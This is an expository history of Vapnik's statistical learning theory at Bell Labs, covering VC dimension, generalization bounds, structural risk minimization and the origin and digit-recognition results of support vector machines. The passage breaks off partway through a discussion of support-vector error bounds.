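# Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory at Bell Labs

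## What did Vapnik bring from Moscow to Bell Labs?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik, born in Tashkent in 1936, laid its foundations with Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow in the 1960s and 1970s. Around the end of 1990 he joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, where a research group was training neural networks to read handwritten digits. He brought an exact statement of the learning problem, a body of theorems about it, and an old algorithm for separating two classes of points, which his new colleagues helped turn into the support vector machine.

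### The learning problem

Suppose a program has a few thousand labeled images of digits to learn from. It could get all of them right by storing each image with its label and answering "seven" to any other image, but it would be useless on new ones. Less crude methods can have a milder version of the same problem. Given enough freedom to adjust, they fit accidents of the particular sample along with the features that distinguish a four from a nine. A perfect score on the examples is therefore, by itself, very weak evidence of how a program will do on new cases. In *Universal Learning Technology*, Vapnik calls learning and generalization one of the oldest problems in natural science and traces the discussion back more than two thousand years.

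His own formulation fits on a page. He gave it to neural network researchers at their NIPS conference in 1991, soon after his arrival. The field had many algorithms, wrote Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, but it lacked a clear mathematical statement of the problem and a general principle for solving it. His statement has three components:

- A generator produces inputs x (images, say), each independently of the others, from a probability distribution P(x) that stays fixed and that nobody knows.
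- A supervisor attaches a response y to each input, following a second fixed and unknown distribution, P(y|x). The same smudged image may get different labels on different occasions.
- A learning machine has a set of functions f(x, w), one for each setting w of its adjustable parameters. It has to choose one of them on the basis of ℓ labeled examples.

In Vapnik's theory, training examples and future examples must come independently from one fixed distribution. This is the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"), and the results that follow all depend on it. If a post office starts handling mail from a country where people cross their sevens, the distribution changes and the theorems no longer apply to its digit reader.

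To compare functions, Vapnik used a loss L(y, f(x, w)), a number for how badly the machine's answer differs from the supervisor's. The *risk* of a function is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y).

In classification the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the risk is simply the probability of an error on a new example, or true error. Nobody can compute it, because P is unknown. What one can compute is the average loss on the training set,

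E(w) = (1/ℓ) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w)),

which Vapnik called the *empirical risk*. In classification it is the training error, the fraction of the training examples that the function gets wrong. The true error minus the training error is the generalization gap.

The obvious approach is to pick the function with the lowest training error and hope that its true error is close to the lowest in the class. This is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. People had long practiced it under other names, since least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with codifying the modern view of it in the 1970s.

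Whether ERM is sound is a harder matter than it looks. The ordinary law of large numbers guarantees that the training error of a single function, fixed in advance, approaches its true error as examples accumulate. But ERM picks its function after looking at the data, and it picks the one with the best score. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a better than even chance that somebody gets ten heads, and that person's coin is as fair as the others. ERM needs a stronger property, *uniform convergence*: the largest gap between training error and true error anywhere in the class has to shrink toward zero. In his 1991 paper Vapnik stressed that this is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent, meaning that the risk of the chosen function converges to the minimum for the class. (Strictly, the equivalence concerns only one side of the gap, the cases where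 training error is too optimistic.)

### Moscow, 1961 to 1990

Vapnik was working at a research institute in Tashkent when Aleksandr Lerner, a leading Soviet cyberneticist visiting on business, agreed to take him to Moscow for a doctorate. He was expected to go home afterward and strengthen the local research community (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015, *Measures of Complexity*). He stayed at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences from 1961 to 1990. Its director liked to encourage rivalry between laboratories, and he let Lerner's group work on pattern recognition to compete with Mark Aizerman's team (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015, *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*). Vapnik and Chervonenkis, a newly hired engineer, began working together there in the autumn of 1962.

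Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first attempt at a theory of learning did not use probability. They imagined N candidate rules, one of them true, and asked how few well-chosen examples would identify it. They hoped the number would be of the order of log N, as in the puzzle of finding one counterfeit coin in a pile of N. But they found a case that needs N − 1 examples.

In March 1963 they turned to statistics and asked for less: a rule that is *probably* *nearly* right. Take a rule whose true error exceeds some tolerance κ. The chance that it nevertheless classifies ℓ independent examples correctly is at most (1 − κ)^ℓ. With N rules in the class, the chance that at least one such bad rule gets through is at most N(1 − κ)^ℓ. To push that chance below η it is enough to have

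ℓ ≥ (ln N + ln(1/η)) / κ.

For a thousand rules, a tolerance of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to 231 examples, compared with 93 for a single rule fixed in advance.

Those two numbers differ because the rule is chosen after seeing the data, but distinguished colleagues refused to believe that this mattered. If the bound (1 − κ)^ℓ holds for every rule, they argued, it holds for the rule the algorithm ends up with. Gammerman and Vovk retell an argument from the summer of 1965 between Chervonenkis and the mathematician Yakov Khurgin. Chervonenkis said that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis in Moscow might be one in 100,000, but that it is much higher for someone who walks into a venereal clinic, and that searching for the best rule is like walking into the clinic. Khurgin protested that Chervonenkis and Vapnik were demanding uniform convergence. Chervonenkis agreed, and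 the term stuck.

The count of rules, N, is useless for a class with infinitely many members, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1966 by replacing N with a measure of how many different labelings a class can produce. What is now called the VC dimension is derived from this measure. Vapnik thought the combinatorial fact at the center of the argument would be very difficult to prove, but Chervonenkis had a proof two months later.

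Publication was slower. Vapnik and Chervonenkis hoped that the Soviet probabilist Andrei Kolmogorov would present their note to the Academy's journal, but he passed it to Boris Gnedenko, who told them their work was not statistics. The institute's director eventually presented it, and the journal filed it under cybernetics. *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968) was three pages long, and the full proofs followed in 1971. A 1974 book added structural risk minimization, a rule for balancing training error against the capacity of the function class.

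Alongside the theorems, the pair worked on a practical method for dividing two sets of points with a flat surface. They called the first version, from 1963 and 1964, the "generalized portrait". The "optimal separating hyperplane", which keeps as far as possible from both sets, appeared in print in 1973. Western accounts often date the whole line of work to the 1960s, which is correct only for the generalized portrait.

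Vapnik did not obtain his higher doctorate until 1984, on his second attempt. Vovk and colleagues write that the delay was mainly due to anti-Semitism at the institute.

### How much the West already knew

Vapnik's mathematics was known in the West before he reached the United States, although *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, a biography on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW), describes his research as "unknown to the Western world" until then. The American Mathematical Society published an English translation of the 1968 note almost at once. Richard Dudley of MIT reviewed it in 1969, and his review opened by calling the results "very interesting", as Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight*. The review even helped Vapnik and Chervonenkis get permission to publish their 1971 paper. The statistician Michael Steele told Bottou that he learned the central lemma from the 1971 paper and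 discussed it with Paul Erdős in 1973 or 1974 (Bottou 2011, *About the origins of the VC lemma*).

Springer published Vapnik's *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data* in English in 1982. In 1986 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth used the term "Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension" in the title of a paper at a leading conference on theoretical computer science, the earliest use that Gammerman and Vovk know of. By 1989, before Vapnik himself worked on neural networks, Haussler and Eric Baum were applying the theory to them, publishing on what size of network gives valid generalization.

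The Franklin Institute's *Vladimir Vapnik*, written for a medal it gave him in 2012, says that the importance of his work began to be *fully recognized* only once he could travel to the United States. The people who knew the theorems in the 1980s were mostly probabilists and theorists. The separating algorithm seems to have spread less than the theorems. Isabelle Guyon, who later shared an office with Vapnik, first became interested in such methods in Paris in 1989 through a paper by the physicists Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth, who had their own optimal-margin algorithm.

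### The group in Holmdel

Sources disagree slightly about when Vapnik moved. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik* dates the move to 1990, as do Vovk and colleagues, and the usual date is the end of that year. The Franklin Institute says he made an extended visit in 1989 and emigrated permanently in 1991. An arrival in the last weeks of 1990, with a permanent post soon afterwards, would fit nearly all of these dates, though no source states this explicitly.

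Vapnik joined Larry Jackel's department, which was close to having a working product. Yann LeCun had arrived there in October 1988 from a postdoctoral year with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, bringing code for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In an interview with Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, LeCun recalled that Jackel's group gave him a big computer and a set of several thousand zip-code digits, enormous for the time, and that within two months he had beaten everyone else's results on it. Development teams at Bell Labs then began building the networks into machines that read checks. On the postal digits that Vapnik used for his 1991 paper, a five-layer convolutional network had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

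Léon Bottou, who had written a neural network simulator with LeCun in France, was also at Bell Labs, as were Corinna Cortes, Yoshua Bengio and Guyon's husband Bernhard Boser, who was designing hardware for neural networks. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, remembers the place as stimulating and competitive. She writes that everybody was working on multilayer networks, and that she had heated discussions with Vapnik, who was promoting the algorithm he had brought from Moscow. In 1991 Boser decided to program it in the three months before he and Guyon left for California, and this work led to the support vector machine.

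LeCun liked the idea and thought the theory "very cute", but he considered it a tangent. He wanted machines that learn their own features from raw images, which a support vector machine does not do. He also objected on principle to favoring a method because its theory is easier when another method works better. Vapnik saw the missing theory as the problem. In his 1991 paper, he thanks Bottou, Jackel and Sara Solla for helping make his argument accessible to neural network people, so the two camps were talking.

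### Two bets

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik wrote down their disagreement as two bets, each for a dinner, with LeCun as witness.

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation (the standard method, which passes error signals backward through the layers to adjust the weights) work well on large data sets. Understanding meant having a theory with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, on the condition that he would still win if he was the one to work it out. In a second bet, Vapnik said that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks like that any more, and Jackel took the other side.

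Jackel and Vapnik each lost the bet he had proposed. The theory Jackel expected by 2000 had not appeared, and in 2005 people, including LeCun, were still training neural networks with backpropagation. But Vapnik's prediction was closer to correct than the result suggests. LeCun told Mitchell that support vector machines and probabilistic models had by then pushed neural networks out of the center of the field, and that people mocked them. LeCun himself stopped working on neural networks for about five years to work on image compression, and returned to them in 2002.

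In the first bet, both men took for granted that the big networks worked, but they disagreed over whether anyone would soon be able to prove why.

### Two books

Vapnik published *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* in the same year as the bets, and *Statistical Learning Theory* in 1998. The first is a short account for a wide readership of statisticians, engineers and computer scientists. It gives the main theorems without proofs and discusses their meaning informally. Even the enlarged 1999 edition has only 334 pages. The second book is the full treatise, at 768 pages, for readers who want the proofs. It covers the estimation of real-valued functions as well as classification, treats support vector methods at length, and includes a theorem on what happens in classes of functions where uniform convergence fails.

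AT&T split up in 1996, between the publication of the two books. The Bell Labs name and the engineers who had built the check readers went to Lucent Technologies. Vapnik stayed with AT&T until 2002, so strictly speaking only the earlier book is a Bell Labs book.

Four questions organize the 1995 volume, with roughly a chapter for each:

1. Under what conditions is ERM consistent?
2. How fast does the risk of the chosen function converge to the best available?
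3. How can one control that rate, and with it the ability to generalize?
4. How can one construct algorithms that exercise this control?

The first two questions appear almost word for word in the 1991 paper, and their answers date from Vapnik's time in Moscow. Structural risk minimization, also an idea from Moscow, addresses the third. In 1991 Vapnik could illustrate it only with modified versions of his colleagues' neural networks. By 1995 he could answer the fourth with a learning machine of his own.

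## What do VC dimension and structural risk minimization guarantee?

Vapnik's answers to the first three of his book's questions all use the VC dimension, a number that measures how flexibly a class of functions can label points. If it is finite, then with enough examples every function in the class has a training error close to its true error, whatever distribution the examples come from. Structural risk minimization uses the VC dimension to choose between classes. The theorems also give numerical error bounds for a particular problem and sample size, but these are disappointingly large for the problems Bell Labs was working on in 1991.

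### Why one function at a time is not enough

For a function fixed in advance, the law of large numbers gives a tight guarantee. With 7,300 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that its true error is no more than 1.4 percentage points above its training error. This guarantee doesn't apply to the function ERM picks. Just as ten heads in a row prove little about someone picked as the luckiest of a thousand coin tossers, a function picked for its low training error may have done well on those examples partly by luck.

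Suppose, however, that on some sample the two errors differ by at most ε for every function in the class at once. Then ERM is safe. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short argument for this. Let f be the function that ERM chooses and g the best function in the class.

- The true error of f is at most its training error plus ε.
- The training error of f is at most that of g, since otherwise ERM would have chosen g.
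- The training error of g is at most its true error plus ε.

So f is at most 2ε worse than g, and uniform convergence makes such samples almost certain once there are enough examples. Sterkenburg stresses that uniform convergence is also useful when the whole class is poor, because the training error will then probably be high, and one can look for another class.

For about twenty years it was unclear whether the consistency of empirical risk minimization (ERM) depends on the whole class of functions or only on those close to the best one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1989 that, except in trivial cases, it depends on the worst function in the class. A case is trivial if one function has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example. ERM then always chooses that function, so it is consistent however badly the others behave. Around 1990 some researchers hoped to replace worst-case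 analysis with a theory of "real" cases, but Vapnik (1999) argued in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that this is impossible for ERM.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of functions *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each point, some function in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension h is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

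Take straight lines in a plane, with a plus for everything on one side of the line and a minus for everything on the other. Three points have 2³ = 8 labelings. If the points do not lie in a row, lines can produce all eight: either the three labels agree, or one point differs and a line can cut it off from the other two. Four points have 16 labelings, and lines never produce more than 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line separates it from them. So h = 3. (Three points in a row cannot get the labels plus, minus, plus, but the definition requires only one set of three that works.)

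In n dimensions, flat surfaces take the place of lines and h = n + 1. This is also the number of adjustable parameters, but in other classes h can differ from the parameter count. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, written at Bell Labs, gives an example that he credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. The class has a single parameter α, and the label of a number x is the sign of sin(αx). For any number of points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and any choice of labels, some α produces those labels. It is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point needs a minus, 100 if the second does, 1,000 if the third does, and so on. For the labels minus, plus, minus, this gives α = 1011π, and the three sines have the right signs. Because this method works for any number of points, h is infinite.

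However, the sines cannot shatter every set of points. Burges shows that none of them can label the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as plus, plus, minus, plus.

Before he came to Bell Labs, Vapnik had already compared these ideas to Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation (Vapnik, 1989, *Inductive Principles of the Search for Empirical Dependences*). If a class can fit any labeling, no data could count against it, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found anything. The match with Popper is loose. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) point out in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* that Popper's own "dimension" of a theory would be 2 for lines in the plane, because he asked for the smallest set that *can* refute a theory, and three points on one line are enough.

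### How the proof works

There are infinitely many lines in the plane, but they can split ℓ points into two labeled classes in at most ℓ² − ℓ + 2 ways. For ten points, this is 92 of the 1,024 possible labelings. For a hundred points, it is 9,902 of roughly 10³⁰.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that if a class of functions has a finite VC dimension h, it can produce at most (eℓ/h)^h labelings of any ℓ points once ℓ exceeds h. This bound grows only as a polynomial in ℓ. Every other class can produce all 2^ℓ labelings of some set of ℓ points, however large ℓ is. Chervonenkis took two months to prove this combinatorial fact.

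The rest of the argument turns an infinite class into a finite one:

1. Imagine a second sample of ℓ examples from the same source. If some function's training error is far below its true error, it is very likely also far below its error on the second sample. It is therefore enough to compare two samples, and nobody needs to know the true error.
2. On these 2ℓ points, functions that give the same labels are interchangeable. At most (2eℓ/h)^h different labelings remain.
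3. Consider one such labeling and its mistakes. All the examples come independently from one source, so it is pure chance which sample each mistake fell into. The probability that the two error rates differ by ε shrinks exponentially with ε²ℓ.
4. The probability that this happens for *any* of the labelings is at most their number times the probability for one.

In his 1991 paper Vapnik gave the result in this form:

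P(largest gap > ε) < (2eℓ/h)^h · exp(−ε²ℓ).

Like the 1963 bound for N rules, this bound multiplies a count by a small probability. As the sample size ℓ grows, the count rises polynomially while the probability falls exponentially, so their product goes to zero.

If h is infinite, the argument fails, and so does the conclusion. Suppose a class shatters a set of a million points, and we draw a thousand training examples uniformly from that set. The class contains a function that labels those thousand correctly and all the other points wrongly. Its training error is 0%, and its true error is at least 99.9%. When h is infinite, the same construction works for any sample size. A finite h is therefore necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence under every distribution, a result that textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. Vapnik still presented it as the answer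 to the field's main question three decades later, in his lecture slides *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning* (2020).

Finite h is necessary only if the guarantee must hold for every distribution. For one particular distribution, a class with infinite h may also work, but the logarithm of the number of labelings on a typical sample must grow more slowly than ℓ.

### The 1991 bound in numbers

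Set the right-hand side of Vapnik's inequality equal to a chosen probability of failure η and solve for ε. Then with probability at least 1 − η, for all functions in the class at once,

true error < training error + √[ (h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln η) / ℓ ].

The distribution does not appear anywhere. Anyone who knows h can calculate the added term before collecting a single example.

A linear classifier that distinguishes one digit from the rest in images of 16 × 16 pixels has 256 inputs, so h = 257. With 7,300 training examples and η = 0.05, the quantity under the root is 1,298/7,300, or 0.178, and the added term is about 42 percentage points. Even if the classifier made no training errors, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 42%, compared with 50% for coin tossing. Bringing the added term down to 5 points would take about a million examples. Yet 7,300 examples are not a small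 sample by Vapnik's own rule of thumb, since ℓ/h is 28 here and he counts a sample as small if the ratio is below about 20.

Earlier versions of the bound were looser. Vapnik writes that the exponent in the 1968 result was eight times smaller, and that Bottou showed him a proof of the better constant in 1991. With the old constant, the added term for the digit classifier would be 119 percentage points, making the bound vacuous.

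Vapnik also had a sharper bound for functions with few training errors. When a function makes no training errors, the added term falls roughly in proportion to h/ℓ rather than to its square root. The digit classifier would then need about 170,000 examples for a 5% guarantee, still far more than anyone at Bell Labs had.

A separate test set gives a much tighter bound on a classifier's error than VC theory does. The postal database in Vapnik's paper included 2,007 test images. Once training is over, the classifier is a fixed function, so the ordinary law of large numbers applies to images not used in training. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 2.7 points above its test error. The VC bound is therefore a poor tool for only certifying a finished classifier. It is useful for showing what generalization depends on and for comparing classes of functions without setting data aside.

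Burges objected to the name "guaranteed risk" for the right-hand side of the bound, because it is a limit on a risk and holds only with a certain probability. Sterkenburg cautions that the 95% applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample, and that concluding anything about the particular classifier it produces takes a further step of reasoning.

### Structural risk minimization

When ℓ/h is large, the added term is small and minimizing the training error is enough. When it is not, one has to control h as well. Structural risk minimization does this as follows:

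1. Before looking at the data, arrange the functions in nested classes, each containing the one before, with h₁ < h₂ < h₃ and so on.
2. In each class, find the function with the lowest training error.
3. Add the term for that class from the bound. The sum is the guaranteed risk.
4. Choose the function with the lowest guaranteed risk.

From each class to the next, the lowest training error can only fall or stay the same, while the added term rises. The best compromise depends on how much data there is. Suppose there are three classes, and for simplicity let their training errors be the same at both sample sizes (with η = 0.05):

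| h | Training error | Guaranteed risk, 10,000 examples | Guaranteed risk, 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 21.4% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5% | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 66.2% | 12.3% |

SRM selects the middle class with a million examples and the simplest class with 10,000, even though the simplest class makes more than twice as many training errors as the middle one. ERM would select the largest class in both cases.

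In step 4, the bound has to hold for all three classes together, so one must divide the permitted probability of failure, η, among them. Giving each class a third of η changes each sum in the table by less than 0.1 point. Sterkenburg explains that the same method works for an infinite sequence of classes, provided their shares add up to no more than η. The first class could get half of η, the second a quarter, and so on. SRM can therefore search through all polynomials, which have infinite h as a single class, but the guarantee gets weaker the further along the sequence the chosen function lies.

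In 1991 Vapnik proposed three ways to build such a sequence for neural networks:

- Increase the number of units in a hidden layer step by step.
- Keep the network fixed and limit the size of its weights, then relax the limit. In practice this means adding a penalty γ‖w‖² to the training error, which neural network researchers already knew as *weight decay*.
- Keep the network fixed and smooth the input images, then reduce the amount of smoothing.

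Harris Drucker's training method, which included a special form of weight decay, brought the convolutional network's error rate on the postal digits down from 5.1% to 4.1%, and Patrice Simard's smoothing brought it to 3.95%. Bottou reached 3.3% with a local variant of SRM, which estimates a function only in the neighborhood of each new image and treats the neighborhood's size as another adjustable parameter.

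Vapnik took these gains as evidence that progress required new principles rather than minor changes to algorithms. It is fair to say that limiting capacity helped, and the results support the general idea of trading fit against capacity. But they do not test the formula, because he gave no value of h for any of these networks, and a guaranteed risk cannot be calculated without h.

### Where the guarantee stops

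The bound covers the worst case, and the actual gap between training error and true error can be much smaller. Burges tried to violate the bound with a "notebook classifier", which records the labels of the first m training examples and gives all remaining examples the same label. Its VC dimension is m. If the two labels are equally common, then with m = 1,000 and 10,000 training examples it has a training error of 45% and a true error of 50%. The gap is 5 percentage points, while the term that the bound adds to the training error is 63 points.

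The bound cannot be made much tighter as long as it has to hold for every distribution. Vapnik notes that known lower bounds differ from his upper bounds mainly by a logarithmic factor. Tighter bounds would have to use information about the distribution, and he knew of no general way to calculate them. A method with infinite h can still work well, as the nearest-neighbor rule often does. This rule gives each new image the label of the most similar training image and has zero training error. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the classical bounds are also vacuous for large neural networks.

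The i.i.d. assumption is reasonable in some applications and false in others. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) consider it safe for a large collection of digits handwritten by many people. Their example of a serious violation is drug discovery. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists test only carefully selected compounds, which are not a random sample. A classifier trained on these compounds may still be useful, but the theorems' guarantees do not apply to it.

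Finally, a small h does not help if no function in the class has a low error. For example, a class whose only function answers "seven" to every image has a VC dimension of 0, and its training error is a very good estimate of its true error, but that true error is around 90%. Choosing a class that has both a small h and a function with low error takes knowledge of the problem, which the theory does not supply. LeCun's convolutional networks had some of this knowledge built in, namely that a stroke means much the same thing wherever it appears in an image. His group's 1989 paper, which Sterkenburg quotes, defended the design on the grounds that fewer free parameters meant a lower VC dimension and a better chance of correct generalization.

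## How did the theory lead to the support vector machine, and how well did it work?

The first test of Vapnik's ideas at Bell Labs appeared in his 1991 paper. He counted three variants of LeCun's five-layer network as structural risk minimization (SRM), and they cut the original network's error rate from 5.1% to as little as 3.3%. The training set had 9,709 postal digits, some handwritten and some printed, but the test set had only 2,007.

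On a test set of this size, the network made about 102 errors and its variants about 82, 79 and 66. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues wrote in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that they became uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty once error rates approached 3%. The program that cut zip codes into single digits had also damaged about 2% of the test digits by losing strokes or including stray ink. When the group later tried local learning, the method that had produced the 3.3% error rate, on a much larger set of digits, it did no better than the network it was meant to improve.

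In 1991 the evidence for structural risk minimization was encouraging but limited, and all of it came from adjusting learning machines that other people had designed for other purposes.

### Three months in 1991

Boser first programmed Vapnik's largest-margin algorithm in its original form, which separates two classes with a flat surface. According to Guyon, this had some success, and Vapnik then suggested adding products of features as inputs. A flat surface in the enlarged space corresponds to a curved one in the original space, so the algorithm could draw more complicated boundaries. But an image with 256 pixels has 32,896 products of two pixels and about 183 million products of four.

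Guyon proposed the "kernel trick" instead, which gives the same result without computing the products. She knew it from the potential function method that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had published in 1964. Vapnik resisted at first because the three belonged to the team that had competed with his own at the Moscow institute, but Boser tried the trick anyway and it worked.

In *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992) reported that a polynomial version classified postal digits slightly better than the five-layer network, and that training took less than an hour on a workstation. They also found that the algorithm could help clean a database, because it gives the most weight to the training images that are hardest to fit. Many of these turned out to be meaningless or ambiguous, so a person could look through them and remove the bad ones.

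The support vector machine (SVM) combined a largest-margin algorithm with the kernel trick. The first version of the algorithm is two or three years older than VC theory's measure of capacity, and the kernel trick came from a rival laboratory. The SVM was not deduced from VC theory, but the theory gave a reason to expect the combination to work. Statisticians had long advised against fitting many parameters to few examples. Cortes and Vapnik recall in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995) that Ronald Fisher recommended a linear rule even for problems where the best rule is quadratic, because a quadratic rule has too many parameters to estimate reliably. In Vapnik's theory, the number of parameters does not matter in itself, and a wide margin can keep capacity low even in a space with millions of dimensions.

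### How the machine works

Label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1. A flat surface consists of the points x for which w·x + b = 0, where w is a vector at right angles to the surface and w·x is a dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). The sign of w·x + b is the predicted label. Since doubling both w and b leaves the surface where it is, one can fix the scale so that the nearest training points get exactly +1 or −1. Every training example then satisfies

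yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1.

With this scale, the margin, which is the distance from the surface to the nearest points on either side, is 1/‖w‖ (many authors add the two sides together and write 2/‖w‖). The shortest w gives the largest margin, so training means minimizing ½‖w‖² while satisfying one such condition per example. This is a quadratic program with a single minimum, so the result does not depend on where the search starts, unlike the result of training a neural network with backpropagation.

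At the minimum, w is a weighted sum of training examples,

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ,

and the weight αᵢ is above zero only for examples that lie exactly at the edge of the margin. These examples are the *support vectors*. One could delete all the others, train again and get the same surface. Burges offers a mechanical picture: each support vector pushes on a stiff sheet with force αᵢ, and the sheet comes to rest where the forces balance.

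To classify a new image x, the machine computes the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b. Here and in training, the images appear only inside dot products. Working in a larger space therefore requires only the dot products in that space, and a *kernel* is a function that calculates them from the original images.

For two points x and z in the plane, take the kernel (x·z)². Multiplying out gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂².

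This is the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(z), where Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). Squaring the single number x·z therefore gives the same result as moving both points into three dimensions and taking the dot product there. For example, no line in the plane separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. With the corners at (±1, ±1), Φ moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, √2, 1) and the other two to (1, −√2, 1). A flat surface halfway between these two points then separates the pairs, with a margin of √2.

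To recognize digits, the Bell Labs group used the kernel (x·z + 1)^d, which covers all products of up to d pixels. Increasing d adds almost no computation, because the computer only has to raise a single number to a higher power. Another popular kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions.

The 1992 algorithm required a surface that separates the training examples without any errors. Cortes and Vapnik removed this restriction with the *soft margin*. Each example gets a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the conditions become yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and training, in its simplest version, minimizes

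½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ.

An example with a slack between 0 and 1 is inside the margin but on the correct side, and one with a slack above 1 is a training error. The user chooses the constant C, and a larger C gives fewer training errors but a narrower margin. Minimizing the number of errors directly would be closer to the original aim, but that problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time.

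The user also has to choose the kernel, and the theory gives little help with this. Burges called the kernel "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters".

### Results on handwritten digits

Cortes and Vapnik trained ten machines, one to recognize each digit, and gave every image the label of the machine with the highest output. With 7,300 postal digits for training and 2,000 for testing, they obtained these results:

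| Degree | Test error | Support vectors per machine | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | 10⁹ |
| 5 | 4.3% | 175 | 10¹² |
| 6 | 4.2% | 185 | 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | 10¹⁶ |

Going from degree 1 to degree 2 reduced the error sharply. At higher degrees, the number of dimensions grew rapidly, but the error barely changed. The largest dimension counts seem too high because they count the same product of pixels again when the order changes. Burges's formula gives about 10¹³ dimensions for degree 7, which is still over a billion times the number of training examples.

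On the same digits, decision trees had error rates of 16% and 17%, the best two-layer neural network 6.6%, and LeCun's five-layer network, by then called LeNet-1, 5.1%. This comparison slightly favors the SVM. Cortes and Vapnik centered, straightened and smoothed the images first, which builds in some knowledge about digits. They also left out the improved networks of 1991, which all had lower error rates than the SVM but were trained on a somewhat larger set.

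The second test used digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Census workers had written NIST's training digits, and high school students had written its test digits. Competitors who had error rates below 1% on held-out training digits did much worse on the students' writing. The i.i.d. assumption rules out this kind of difference between training and test data. LeCun and colleagues explain that they could not use their full set of SRM-based methods on data divided this way, so they mixed the two sources to make new training and test sets, which became known as MNIST.

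Cortes and Vapnik had only two weeks for this test, so they tried a single degree, 4, without any preprocessing. Their SVM, trained on 60,000 digits and tested on 10,000, had an error rate of 1.1%. The test was part of a benchmark that Bottou, Cortes and colleagues, including LeCun and Vapnik, published in 1994 as *Comparison of classifier methods*. LeNet-1 had an error rate of 1.7%, and LeNet-4, a larger network designed for the bigger database, matched the SVM's 1.1%. In the later version of the benchmark by LeCun and colleagues, LeNet-5 reached 0.9% and a committee of three LeNet-4 networks reached 0.7%. Both were also trained on distorted copies of the original images. All these error rates are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points.

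The SVM took 2 seconds to read a digit, compared with 0.03 seconds for LeNet-4, and needed 11 megabytes of memory, compared with 0.068. LeCun and colleagues expected neural networks' advantage in speed and memory to increase as databases grew.

They still called the SVM's accuracy "most remarkable", because it had no knowledge of the geometry of images. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would leave all the dot products, and therefore the error rate, unchanged. Burges notes that this "act of vandalism" would severely handicap a convolutional network, which depends on neighboring pixels belonging together. Vapnik saw the SVM's accuracy without such knowledge as evidence that one general method could serve many problems. But the SVM was also ignoring a lot of information about images, which was essentially LeCun's complaint.

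### What was guaranteed?

In a space of n dimensions, flat surfaces have a VC dimension h of n + 1. At degree 2, h is therefore about 33,000, and with only 7,300 training examples, the VC bound based on this h guarantees nothing. Burges proved that the whole family of SVMs with a given kernel also has an h of n + 1 if C can take any value, and that h can be infinite for the exponential kernel.

Cortes and Vapnik relied on two other arguments, one about support vectors and one about the size of the weights. The support-vector bound is

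expected true error ≤ expected number of support vectors / number of training examples.

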